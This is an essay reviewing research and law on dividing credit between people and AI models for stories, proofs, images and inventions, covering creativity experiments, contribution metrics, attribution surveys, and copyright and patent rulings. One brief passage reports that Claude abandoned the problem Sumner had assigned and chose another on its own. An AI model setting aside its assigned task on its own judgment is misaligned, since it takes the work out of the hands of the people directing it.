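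The model's stories averaged 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, and the people's averaged 4.35. The people's stories were more varied, scoring 0.53 on a measure of how much stories from the same prompt differed in content, compared with 0.19 for the model's. In two of the model's chains, for instance, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. When people revised a story, they often cut or transformed parts of the plot, while the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what was there.

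When people took one role and the model did the rest, the finished stories didn't differ significantly in creativity from the all-AI stories, but their variety depended on which role people took. Variety was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they only reviewed. The stories people revised had the lowest creativity score of the four groups (4.54), while those people planned kept most of their variety through all the model's later rewriting, without a clear loss of quality.

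So the model accounted for most of the stories' rated quality, while people accounted for most of the differences between them. That supports Coral Hart's claim to have put something of herself into her romances, since she plans them and leaves the drafting to AI. The result for reviewers seems less favorable to the nurse, who also worked by commenting on drafts. But Li and colleagues' reviewers each commented only once and never saw the result, and the model often ignored their advice, whereas the nurse could reject drafts until the model did what she wanted.

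The all-human score of 4.35 came from chains of six strangers who earned $3.25 each for about 20 minutes' work, so it doesn't measure what good writers can do. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers with graduate training and had them compete with three models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7 percent of the time. After further training on the authors' complete works, the models won 62 percent of the time. Ordinary readers preferred the AI versions in both cases. The experiment had no group in which writers and models worked together, but it shows that comparisons of person and model overlook the contribution of the acclaimed authors, whose books improved the models even though they took no part in the experiment.

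How well a model does alone also depends on how the experimenters set it up. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people with GPT-4 giving a single answer and with two copies of GPT-4 exchanging criticism and revisions about four times. Judges rated the ideas on three problems, such as how society could save water. The paired copies beat the human pairs on creativity on all three, but the single answer was no better than the human pairs on the water problem. A person who improves on a model's first answer might therefore add no more than a second copy of the model would have, though the study didn't test people working with GPT-4. By contrast, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, in *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, cite a 2026 study by Rondini and colleagues in which models did worse at creative work alone than with human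 guidance.

Doshi and Hauser's finding about variety has held up well:

- *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons of people with and without AI and found a large loss of variety among those who used it (g = −0.86).
- In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ones in all five datasets, though the size of the difference ranged from small to enormous.
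- *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories by models of many makes and sizes were more alike than stories people had posted online in response to the same prompts.

The main counterexample comes from outside the laboratory. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that after the free image generator Stable Diffusion came out, people who made images with AI contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. Both groups chose their own projects, whereas most experiments give everyone the same few prompts. They also chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with.

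Overall, the 2024 findings have held up in newer experiments, but most of these used old models. Li and colleagues' story experiment and Riedl and Weidmann's quiz analysis both came out in the autumn of 2026 and used models from 2024 or earlier. If current models do better alone, a person has less room to improve on them, and experiments with GPT-4 Turbo can't show whether people still find ways to do so.

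### Counting the bits in a prompt

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a way to measure the person's share of a single text. They start from information theory, in which an event carries more information the less likely it was. If a model gives a word a one-in-eight chance of coming next, that word carries log2(8) = 3 bits. If the user's prompt raises the chance to one in two, the word carries only 1 bit, so the prompt accounts for the other two. For a whole text, the share is

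human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

Here x is the prompt the person typed and y is the finished text. I(y) is the number of bits in the text when the model isn't given the prompt, and I(y|x) is the number when it is.

Suppose a paragraph carries 600 bits without the prompt and 420 bits with it. The prompt accounts for 180 bits, so the person's contribution is 180/600, or 30 percent.

Measuring contributions in bits is much better than counting words. Marche told ChatGPT that Peggy Firmin had died on a bridge on August 14. A model would almost never produce these details by itself but is almost certain to produce them when given his instructions, so he gets credit for most of the bits in them even though ChatGPT wrote the sentences. His request for a simile about coffee didn't mention fog, so most of the bits in "fog" aren't his.

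Xie and colleagues tested the measure by reducing what they gave models from a complete text to polish, to a summary, to only a title or subject. The human share fell as expected. Human annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of cases and agreed with the measure about which case had the larger human contribution in 95.93 percent of them. That figure somewhat overstates the measure's accuracy, because they used only pairs whose human shares differed by more than ten percentage points. In two examples from real ChatGPT conversations, the person's share was 92.86 percent for an editing request and 16.14 percent for a piece of creative writing.

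The formula uses only the prompt and the final text, so it ignores rejected drafts. Suppose the writer of the 600-bit paragraph ran her prompt 16 times and kept the best result. Her choice adds at most 4 bits, the equivalent of four yes-or-no decisions. Adding these to her 180 bits raises her share only from 30 to 30.7 percent, yet her choice may be the reason the paragraph is any good. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, editing and arranging can be significant creative work, and that their formula doesn't measure creativity or originality.

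The measure also ignores where the prompt came from. A student who pastes in a stranger's essay and asks for light polishing will get a very high human share, even though the stranger wrote the essay. Sumner would get almost no share for telling Claude to keep going on the Riemann hypothesis, although there would probably have been no result without him. A one-sentence idea also counts for less in a long story than in a short one, because the model writes more of the text.

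Some of the bits in the remaining 70 percent come from chance rather than from the model, because the program draws each word at random. A string of random letters carries far more bits than a good sentence of the same length, even though nobody deserves credit for it.

A record of the whole process would capture more than the prompt does. In *Cognitive Trajectory Modeling*, Davis (2026) proposes coding each moment of a collaboration as exploring (+1), committing to something (−1) or waiting (0), then adding up the codes over time. The curve could distinguish someone who tried many possibilities from someone who accepted the first draft. But it describes how people worked and doesn't measure how much of the result is due to them. Davis presents a theory and doesn't report an experiment.

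### Dividing one result between two contributors

Suppose we had reliable scores showing that a person alone would achieve 0.2 of some goal, a model alone 0.5, and the two together 1.0.

One rule credits the person and the model each with what they add to the other's solo score. If they score 1.0 together, and the model scores 0.5 alone and the person 0.2, then the person adds 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the model adds 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. These credits total 1.3, which exceeds the joint score because the rule counts the 0.3 gained by working together twice, once for each of them.

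The Shapley value avoids this. To calculate it, we imagine the person and the model joining the work one after the other, credit each with the improvement when they join, and average each one's credit over both orders.

| Who starts | Person's credit | Model's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The shares now add up to 1. The rule gives each partner half when neither could have done anything alone, as may have been true of Alpöge and Claude.

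But each of them gets half because the rule treats all necessary participants the same, whatever they did. If Sumner's encouragement was necessary for the August result, he gets half of that too. If we count the power station as a third participant, since Claude can't run without electricity, each share drops to a third. The Shapley value divides a result among the things it depended on, but we first have to decide which of them can deserve credit.

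The shares also change when the model improves. If a new model could reach 0.9 alone and the pair still reached 1.0, the person's Shapley value would fall from 0.35 to 0.15, although she had done the same work.

The mathematician Qi Guo of Renmin University of China accepts a stronger consequence of this kind. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that when we evaluate a paper as a human contribution, we should subtract every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. In the example, the person gets credit for the 0.5 she adds to the model, but only 0.1 once the better model arrives. If she works alone and reaches 0.2, she may get nothing. Guo's shares can't add up to more than the result, because he regards AI as a tool and gives the model no credit.

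Guo's practical reason for treating handmade work this way is that nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from the style of a paper. A rule that rewarded work done by hand would therefore reward people for hiding their use of AI, while under his rule they gain nothing by lying. The contributions that remain after the subtraction are choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Guo compares AI tools to high-speed rail, which takes mathematicians much farther but leaves them to choose the destination.

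The rule makes sense for judging what a paper adds beyond what anyone could already get from a standard model. It is a poor way to decide who did the work, because a mathematician who spends a year on a calculation has still done it, even if a model could do it in an afternoon.

Guo's rule would also be hard to apply fairly. If a model reproduces a lemma in one attempt out of 20, someone has to decide whether that counts. A step is also much easier to reproduce after reading the finished paper than to find, so a fair test would have to give the model only what was known beforehand. The list of what remains may also soon be out of date. Guo puts choosing the problem first, but in August Claude abandoned the problem Sumner had given it and chose another, which it solved.

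## How people assign credit when a model took part

When people decide whom to praise for a book or a picture, they rely on what they have heard about how it was made and on their own rules about what deserves credit, rather than calculating anything like a Shapley value. Surveys and experiments can measure both what people have heard and the rules they apply. They rarely show who actually made something, because in most of them the researchers invent the story and decide beforehand who did what.

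### One program, described in two ways

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a computer program, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. A Paris collective called Obvious, which received all the money, had selected, printed and marketed the picture, apparently using slightly altered code by a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat. Christie's still announced that the picture was "not the product of a human mind".

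In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues tested whether people assign credit differently when an AI is described as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist that acted by itself. About 320 people read a story about a picture made with AI that used one of these descriptions. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and drew a fine. The readers then rated how responsible each party was: the AI, the artist who trained it, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work it had learned from. They also divided $400,000 in winnings or fines among the humans.

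Readers of the agent version gave the AI and the technologist more responsibility, and the artist less. Epstein and colleagues report test statistics instead of averages, but these imply shifts of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The division of money changed more, with the artist's share about 0.6 standard deviations lower in the agent version and the technologist's about 0.5 higher. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average reader of the tool version gave the artist a larger share than about 73 percent of the agent version's readers did. In both versions, the artist still ranked first among the humans, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

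The AI couldn't receive any of the money, so describing it as an agent shifted credit from one person to another. Readers seem to have treated what the AI did by itself as partly the work of whoever built it. If so, Obvious's publicity made its own claim to the $432,500 look weaker.

The word "agent" may not fully explain the difference in credit. The AI also acted independently in one story, while a person operated it in the other. Someone who gives the artist less credit in the first story may be responding sensibly to different facts. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the AI's behaviour from that of the human-sounding language.

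A later experiment on harm suggests that who carries out an act strongly affects how people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged cases of computer hacking in which either a person or an AI system gave the instructions and the other carried them out. At a medium level of agency, participants put more of the blame on whichever did the hacking.

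### The same model behind three screens

The evidence that Epstein and colleagues' result holds for language models is indirect. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) asked 18 writers, half of them professionals, to write for 15 minutes with one of three systems built on GPT-3.5. All three systems continued the writer's text by about a paragraph and differed only in how they looked. "Wordsworth" was a chat partner with a robot icon, "Autowrite" was a panel of menus and sliders, and "Magic Quill" was a single button with sparkles.

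In interviews afterwards, Autowrite users looked for control in the menus and sliders, while Wordsworth users talked more about who had contributed ideas. Carrera and colleagues conclude that the screen's design influences what people think makes a text theirs.

With six writers per system and no ratings, this evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. It is also weaker than it looks because three of the four writers quoted to show the effect of Wordsworth were non-professionals. Carrera and colleagues found that non-professionals generally cared most about ideas, while professionals cared more about style and wording. The list of participants also shows that one of those three quoted writers had used Autowrite.

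The sliders are more revealing, because they show that a writer can feel in control of a text by adjusting settings that have no effect on it. Carrera and colleagues had left the sliders unconnected so that the three systems would write alike. One user noticed that turning down the "verbosity" made little difference, but another said that changing the parameters gave her more control over her work and made her more confident in it.

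### Calling it a tool and crediting it anyway

When researchers ask people directly, many say that AI is a tool. In *Creative Agents*, Moruzzi (2023) describes a July 2021 survey of 161 people. Each respondent read two short stories, one about painting a picture and one about discovering a vaccine, in which a human, an AI system or a team of both did the work. They rated how much agency and creativity each had shown and how much each deserved to be considered the author.

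Respondents rated AI systems significantly lower on agency and creativity than humans who did the same task. The more agency respondents saw in a human or an AI system, the more creative they thought it was and the more willing they were to call it an author. This fits the agency requirement as an account of how people use the word "creative". But the correlation doesn't show that respondents inferred one rating from the other, since someone who is impressed by AI may rate it highly on everything.

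Even when a story explicitly described a human and an AI system creating something together, most respondents called the AI a mere "tool" of the human in their written comments, though Moruzzi gives no percentage in her summary. She warns that people might answer differently now that they can talk to such systems in ordinary language. Her original paper proposed rethinking terms such as "agency" and "authorship", but she now worries that calling AI a collaborator hides the work of the creators, annotators and engineers behind it.

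People who call something a tool may still give it some of the credit. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which participants insisted that AI driving assistants were just tools but held them partly responsible for how well the driver did. They didn't hold an instrument without AI responsible in this way. So someone who says "it's only a tool" in a survey wouldn't necessarily give the user all the credit.

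### Whose name goes on the postcard

For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues had 30 people each post four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York on a website in July 2022. Each participant wrote one card alone, changed up to 30 words in one written by GPT-3, chose one from three GPT-3 drafts, and accepted one GPT-3 card unchanged. They then marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI".

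On average, participants said that all the GPT-3 cards should belong more to the AI. Yet when they filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI on any of these cards. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Some participants said the AI was only a tool for expressing what the writer wanted to say, and others feared that a friend would be offended.

The experiment also tested something close to Germani and Spitale's claim that selection is the decisive human act. Participants felt no more ownership or control when they chose one card out of three than when they took the only card on offer. Editing a card did increase their sense of control. Choosing from three postcards involves far less selection than Marche's repeated refreshing, but the result is some evidence that picking a text doesn't feel much like writing it.

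In a second experiment, in December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people two finished postcards each and told them that one was by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. People felt slightly more ownership of the "AI" card than of Sasha's, and only the label can explain the difference. This time they picked the author of each card from a menu, and 71 credited the AI for the "AI" card while 79 credited the human for Sasha's. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test statistic is too large to come from those counts, so it is safer to treat the two rates as similar.

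The difference between the experiments was much larger. Less than a quarter of participants named the AI when they had to type an author's name, compared with about three quarters when "AI" was on a menu. The menu probably explains much of this difference, but the second group also had to consider a human ghostwriter, which may have made them more concerned with fairness.

People also have a practical reason not to mention that they used AI. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 people read about employees who got help from AI, from a coworker or from nobody. They rated the employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than those in the other two groups. Someone who hides a model's part in her work may know what it did but not want to look lazy.

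### What earns credit from colleagues

To find out which kinds of help people think deserve credit, He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 of their colleagues at IBM to imagine writing something for work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for about half of them and another employee for the rest. Respondents rated 18 kinds of contribution on a scale from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) through 0 (the two are equal authors) to +3 (the partner is the sole author). A score of −2 means thanking the partner without giving authorship, and −1 means naming the partner as a secondary author.

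| What the partner does | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes as much as you do | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turns your notes into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Writes the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the complete text unasked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI partner usually got less credit than the human for the same contribution, although the differences for new ideas, turning notes into prose and writing without being asked could be due to chance. Two of the survey's questions describe the same contribution, writing "the full text" or "the complete text" on request, so they provide a check on how steady the answers are. The AI's score differed by 0.2 between them. The AI scored about 0.6 below the human on both, so that gap is probably more than noise.

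The respondents gave more credit for content than for form, which fits the philosophical idea that an author decides what matters most in a work. But they gave an AI that turned someone's notes into prose an equal share of the authorship, and an AI that added new ideas only a secondary share. By this standard, the professor Jones, who supplied the thesis and the structure and let a model write the draft, would be no more than an equal author. An employee who works on a company's AI products expressed a view more favorable to Jones in an interview with He and Do, reported in *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*. The employee said that when a person connects the ideas and AI only helps put them into words, all of the text is the AI's but the thoughts are still the person's.

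Respondents also relied on a premise of the tool view, that a model acts only when someone asks it to. They gave an AI significantly more credit for writing a whole text unasked than for writing one on request, but made no significant distinction for a human partner. When asked how they had decided, 82 percent of those with an AI partner said initiative was important, compared with 62 percent of those with a human partner. This is a double standard unless something else distinguishes the two, such as a human colleague having her own reasons for agreeing to help. Some respondents gave a different reason, that the person who starts the work and decides to publish it has to answer for it.

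Respondents may have given AI lower scores partly because they were generous to themselves. They were dividing credit between themselves and their partner, so every point an AI lost went to them. Whether the helper is a person or an AI seems to matter less when people judge someone else. In a 2025 study cited by Cao, Formosa and colleagues asked 602 people about a novelist who had received a little, some or a lot of help from either a person or an AI. The more help the novelist had, the less people regarded her as the author, and it made little difference whether the help came from a person or an AI.

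The IBM survey did not sample the general public, and almost a third of its respondents developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs. They also judged one-line descriptions rather than real texts, so they couldn't see whether the AI's new ideas were any good, and several said that quality would affect their answer. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) reports that in image editing, too, people who judged their own work with AI did not treat the amount of activity as a direct measure of credit.

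### Credit, blame and a model trained on one's own writing

The largest of these experiments tested the credit-blame asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and others had predicted. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin wrote the post without a language model, with a standard one, or with one trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then gave Robin credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

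The table shows how many points Robin gained or lost by using a model instead of writing by hand. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the handwritten condition.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, own-writing model | Blame, standard model | Blame, own-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
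| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model significantly reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries, but it didn't significantly reduce the blame in any of them. In the United Kingdom, it increased the blame. This supports the prediction that people who use language models get less credit but no less blame.

Robin also got more blame than credit for the handwritten post, so the asymmetry exists even without AI. Earp and colleagues caution against comparing the two scales directly, since 60 points of credit may not equal 60 points of blame. The changes within each scale are better evidence. Robin is an unusually careless user, and people might blame someone less if she had checked every claim and missed one well-hidden error, but the experiment didn't test this.

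According to Neuroscience News, participants in the study of driving assistants held the assistants more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. If people generally share credit with a machine but leave the blame with its user, that would explain both this result and the previous one.

Robin regained most of the lost credit when the model was trained on Robin's own writing. Credit was 14 points higher than with the standard model in the United Kingdom and nearly 18 points higher in the United States and Singapore, although the five-point gain in China could be due to chance. Participants explained that the output came from Robin's earlier work and ideas. Credit was still four to seven points lower than for writing by hand in all three countries. None of these differences was significant, but Earp and colleagues' description of the credit as about the same is a little too strong.

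These participants apparently saw a model trained on someone's writing as similar to the historian's program, which draws on notes she has already thought through. But the model also keeps what it learned earlier from other people's writing. A new claim in Robin's post may have come from those people, and a reader who hears only that the model was "trained on Robin's writing" can't tell whether it did.

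Draxler and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their first experiment, half of the participants got postcards from a version of GPT-3 trained on their own writing, and the rest got postcards from the ordinary version. The two groups felt equally little ownership. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. More importantly, Draxler and colleagues told both groups that the model was personalised, so the groups differed only in the model's training. Earp and colleagues varied only what people believed. Both results could be right if the belief affects people's judgements and the training itself doesn't.

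### What users notice about their own part

In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people developed an idea with a model and then rated who had done more of the creative thinking, from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI. The average was 40 when the user led and the model made suggestions, and also 40 when the model led and produced its result in one shot. Both groups therefore gave themselves slightly more than half the credit, although the second had presumably done much less. This suggests that users can misjudge their own contribution, even though they know more about their work than a stranger reading about Robin does.

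Credit becomes harder to assign over time, because users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it, as *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports. Some software also removes the marks that show what AI contributed. He and Do interviewed 12 people who work on business AI products, two of whom had designed tools that colour the table entries filled in by AI. The colour disappears once a person has reviewed or revised an entry, so it then looks the same as one that a person typed.

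Conversation logs can show model contributions that users overlook. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) points out that methods for tracing who wrote which words miss how the goals of the work came about. It breaks each goal into specific requirements and traces who introduced or influenced each one during a conversation. It applies this method to 638 logs of real collaborations. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), the results suggest that models have limited influence on the overall direction of the work but more influence on smaller requirements and decisions, which users don't always recognise.

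A user in this position could honestly say that the idea was hers and that she was in charge throughout, even though the model had settled many details that she never thought of as decisions. The nurse might remember choosing the porter's loneliness as the subject of her story and not notice that the model had picked his age, the season and the colour of the envelope. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that a record of who contributed what can't settle whether such details should reduce her credit, because that depends on the obligations and norms of the setting.

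## How copyright and patent law treat works made with AI

Courts and government offices rely mainly on statutes to decide who counts as an author or inventor. The author of a book or picture gets the exclusive right to copy it, and an inventor, or more often her employer, can stop others from making or selling the invention for about 20 years. Who qualifies depends on what "author" and "inventor" mean in the particular law.

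### A photograph of Oscar Wilde

In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without Sarony's permission. When he sued, the company argued that a photograph is the product of a machine and so has no author. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the Court defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and credited Sarony with posing Wilde, choosing and arranging the costume and draperies, and bringing out the expression he wanted.

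In Burrow-Giles v. Sarony, the Supreme Court left open whether an ordinary photograph that simply records what was in front of the camera has an author. So people who use AI can cite the case because Sarony used a machine, and officials can cite it because he made many decisions about the picture.

Two later cases concerned people who gave instructions to other people. In the 1980s a charity, the Community for Creative Non-Violence, asked the artist James Earl Reid to make a sculpture it had thought of. The Supreme Court held that Reid was an author because he had sketched the design and carried it out. An appeals court had already said that the charity's detailed suggestions didn't make the charity a joint author, because they were only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. In the other case, a man named Andrien told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a collection of maps. The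 court held that Andrien was the author because the printer had changed nothing of substance.

The charity in the Reid case resembles a patron who commissions an altarpiece, while Andrien resembles someone who dictates a letter. Much of the American dispute over AI pictures is about whether a person who writes prompts is more like the charity or Andrien.

### A form that named a machine

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether a machine could be an author by applying to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed his program, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's only author and himself as the copyright's owner, and stated that the program had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

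The US Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at what else it says about authors. An author owns her copyright as soon as she creates the work, and it lasts until 70 years after her death. Her widower, children or grandchildren can inherit some of her rights. She may have a nationality and a home country, and she has to sign to transfer the copyright. Machines have no heirs, nationality or signature. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people own, use and repair.

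The judges added that no single item on this list is required for authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that qualified for copyright, even though the law didn't let them own the copyrights. The judges argued instead that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human.

The judges also relied on a 1978 report by a commission that Congress had set up. The commission described a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, as an "inert instrument" that did only what someone directed it to do, which is close to Lovelace's description of the Analytical Engine. The judges used the report as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, so it doesn't matter to their argument whether the description fits a current AI agent.

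Thaler pointed out that a company can be the legal author of what its employees write. The judges replied that under the Act the employer is only "considered the author", and that a human must have created the work first. They were right about the wording, but the rule shows that American law has long given the title of author to organisations for works they did not write.

The Act also has something like the joint view. Two or more authors make a joint work if they intend their contributions to become "inseparable or interdependent parts of a unitary whole". The judges said a model can't be one of those authors because machines have no minds and intend nothing. Their only argument for this was the wording of the Act, and they needed no other to interpret it.

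The ruling doesn't contradict the agent view. The judges accepted Thaler's claim that the machine had made the picture by itself, and decided only that such a picture has no author under the Act. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but too late for the court to consider it. The judges said that the author of a work made with AI can be the person who "created, operated, or used" the program. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) therefore predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, since applicants can nominally put that person's name on the form.

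The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes that human authorship is required. That is a fair summary of current law, but the Court's refusal to hear the case doesn't mean that it agrees with the ruling.

### Six hundred prompts and seven

Jason Allen raised the question that Thaler had raised too late, whether a person who uses AI to make a work can be its author. In 2022 his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He had made it with the image generator Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts by his count, then revised it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He applied for copyright as the author of the whole picture and sued when the Copyright Office refused.

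In its January 2025 report, the Office concluded that, in general, with the technology then available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make someone the author of the output (quoted in full in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). Like the charity's suggestions to Reid, a prompt conveys ideas, and the system turns them into a particular picture.

The report illustrates this with a picture of a cat in a robe. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture matched the prompt in some respects, but the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or the clothes under the robe. The cat also had a human hand, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Sarony, by contrast, could see what would be in his photograph before he took it.

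The Office also notes that the same prompt can produce different pictures. This is weaker evidence that users don't control the output, because Midjourney users can get nearly the same picture each time by fixing the "seed", the number from which the program starts. But repeating a picture doesn't mean the user chose what is in it. If the prompt asks only for a cat, the user hasn't chosen its breed, even if the same cat appears every time.

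Allen's effort doesn't help his claim, because the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about telephone listings that copyright rewards originality, not hard work. The Copyright Office thinks that picking his favourite picture doesn't help either. If each of his 624 prompts produced four pictures, as is usual for Midjourney, he chose one out of about 2,500, which takes as much information as about 11 yes-or-no decisions. His prompts must have influenced the picture more than this choice did, but the Office treats them as ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

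Selecting and arranging many items can count as authorship. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office registered the text of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney. A person can also own the parts of an AI picture that come from her own drawing, if the drawing is still visible. The test in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) is whether a human determined enough of the expressive elements.

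By this standard, Marche could probably register the order he put the passages in and any sentences he wrote himself, but not the line about fog, even though he selected it.

The disagreement in Allen's case was over the part of his picture that Midjourney generated, which he refused to disclaim. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers say that he could probably have registered his own changes if he had disclaimed that part. They also say that the Office has registered thousands of works made with AI. A year earlier, the Office had reported registering hundreds of works that contained AI-generated material.

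As of June 2026, Law360's page tracking *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no decision. The Copyright Office wants the judge to defer to its findings and ask only whether substantial evidence supports them. If he does and the Office wins, the ruling will show only that its view of Allen's prompts was reasonable, not that it was correct.

A newer dispute involves a character made with far fewer prompts. Tung Tung Sahur, which looks like a cartoon stick, became one of the best-known of the absurd AI-made memes called "Italian brainrot". Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports that it took seven prompts to create and that a legal battle is under way over who owns it, if anyone does.

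The Office considers 624 prompts as insufficient as seven, because more attempts give the user more pictures to choose from without giving her more control over any of them. This reasoning is convincing if she keeps trying until she sees something she likes, but less so if each prompt corrects a particular fault in the last picture and the results move steadily towards what she had in mind. The nurse worked in the second way when she had the model cut a character and move a scene. A court could tell the two methods apart by reading the prompts in order, but the Office's rule gives it little reason to do so.

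### Who conceives an invention

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Under patent law, the inventor is whoever had the idea, even if somebody else built the invention. So a person who supplies an idea and leaves the execution to a model has a weak claim to a copyright but a strong claim to a patent. Patent claims become difficult when the model supplies the idea.

American courts call forming the idea for an invention "conception". The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) quotes the leading cases, which require the inventor to have in mind "a particular solution to the problem at hand", not just a goal or a research plan. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could make the invention without extensive research or experiments.

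An inventor doesn't need to know that her idea will work. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with a compound called AZT, and researchers at the National Institutes of Health then tested it against the virus. A court held in 1994 that this testing didn't make the researchers inventors, because the company's scientists had already conceived the treatment.

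When several people work on an invention, courts use a three-part test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). To be a joint inventor, a person must do all of the following:

1. Contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or to "reducing it to practice", which roughly means making it work.
2. Make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention.
3. Do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

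The first condition needs care, because building something that another person conceived doesn't normally make someone an inventor. The exception is in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where sometimes nobody can have a definite idea of a compound until an experiment produces it, so conception and reduction to practice happen together.

### One molecule under two sets of rules

Suppose a chemist asks a general-purpose language model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein in the lungs without harming the liver. The model proposes a structure that nobody has described before. She makes it by standard methods, and it works. Her company wants to patent the molecule and name her as the inventor.

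The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024) applied the *Pannu* test, normally used for joint inventors, to a single person working with AI. This let examiners ask whether the person had contributed enough to count as an inventor. The guidance acknowledged that an AI system "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship". Examiners were to reject any claim if no human had contributed significantly to the invention it covered.

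The chemist would probably have failed this test. The guidance said that someone who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor, and neither is someone who merely recognises the value of its output, especially when others in the field would see it too. Making the molecule by standard methods wouldn't have been enough either. Her best hope would have been to show that she had worded her request in a way that drew out this particular solution, or that nobody could have had a definite idea of the molecule before her experiment succeeded.

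A person who changes a molecule suggested by an AI system has a stronger claim to be an inventor than one who leaves it as it is. In the USPTO's *Example 2*, which accompanied the 2024 guidance, an AI system scores about 20,000 known compounds by how strongly it predicts they will bind to a protein involved in prostate cancer. A professor, Marisa, picks the top six. Her colleague Naz makes them and finds that the best one also binds to the healthy form of the protein, so they work out a modified version together. Marisa and Naz are the inventors of that version. The data scientist who trained the system is not an inventor, because she didn't have this problem in mind. Neither is the AI expert who ran it for them.

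In the second half of the example, the AI system designs the compound, but Marisa and Raghu built the system for this purpose. Marisa chose five properties that a successful drug should have, and Raghu designed and trained the program to optimise for them. The Patent Office considered both of them inventors of the molecule, although neither had thought of its structure.

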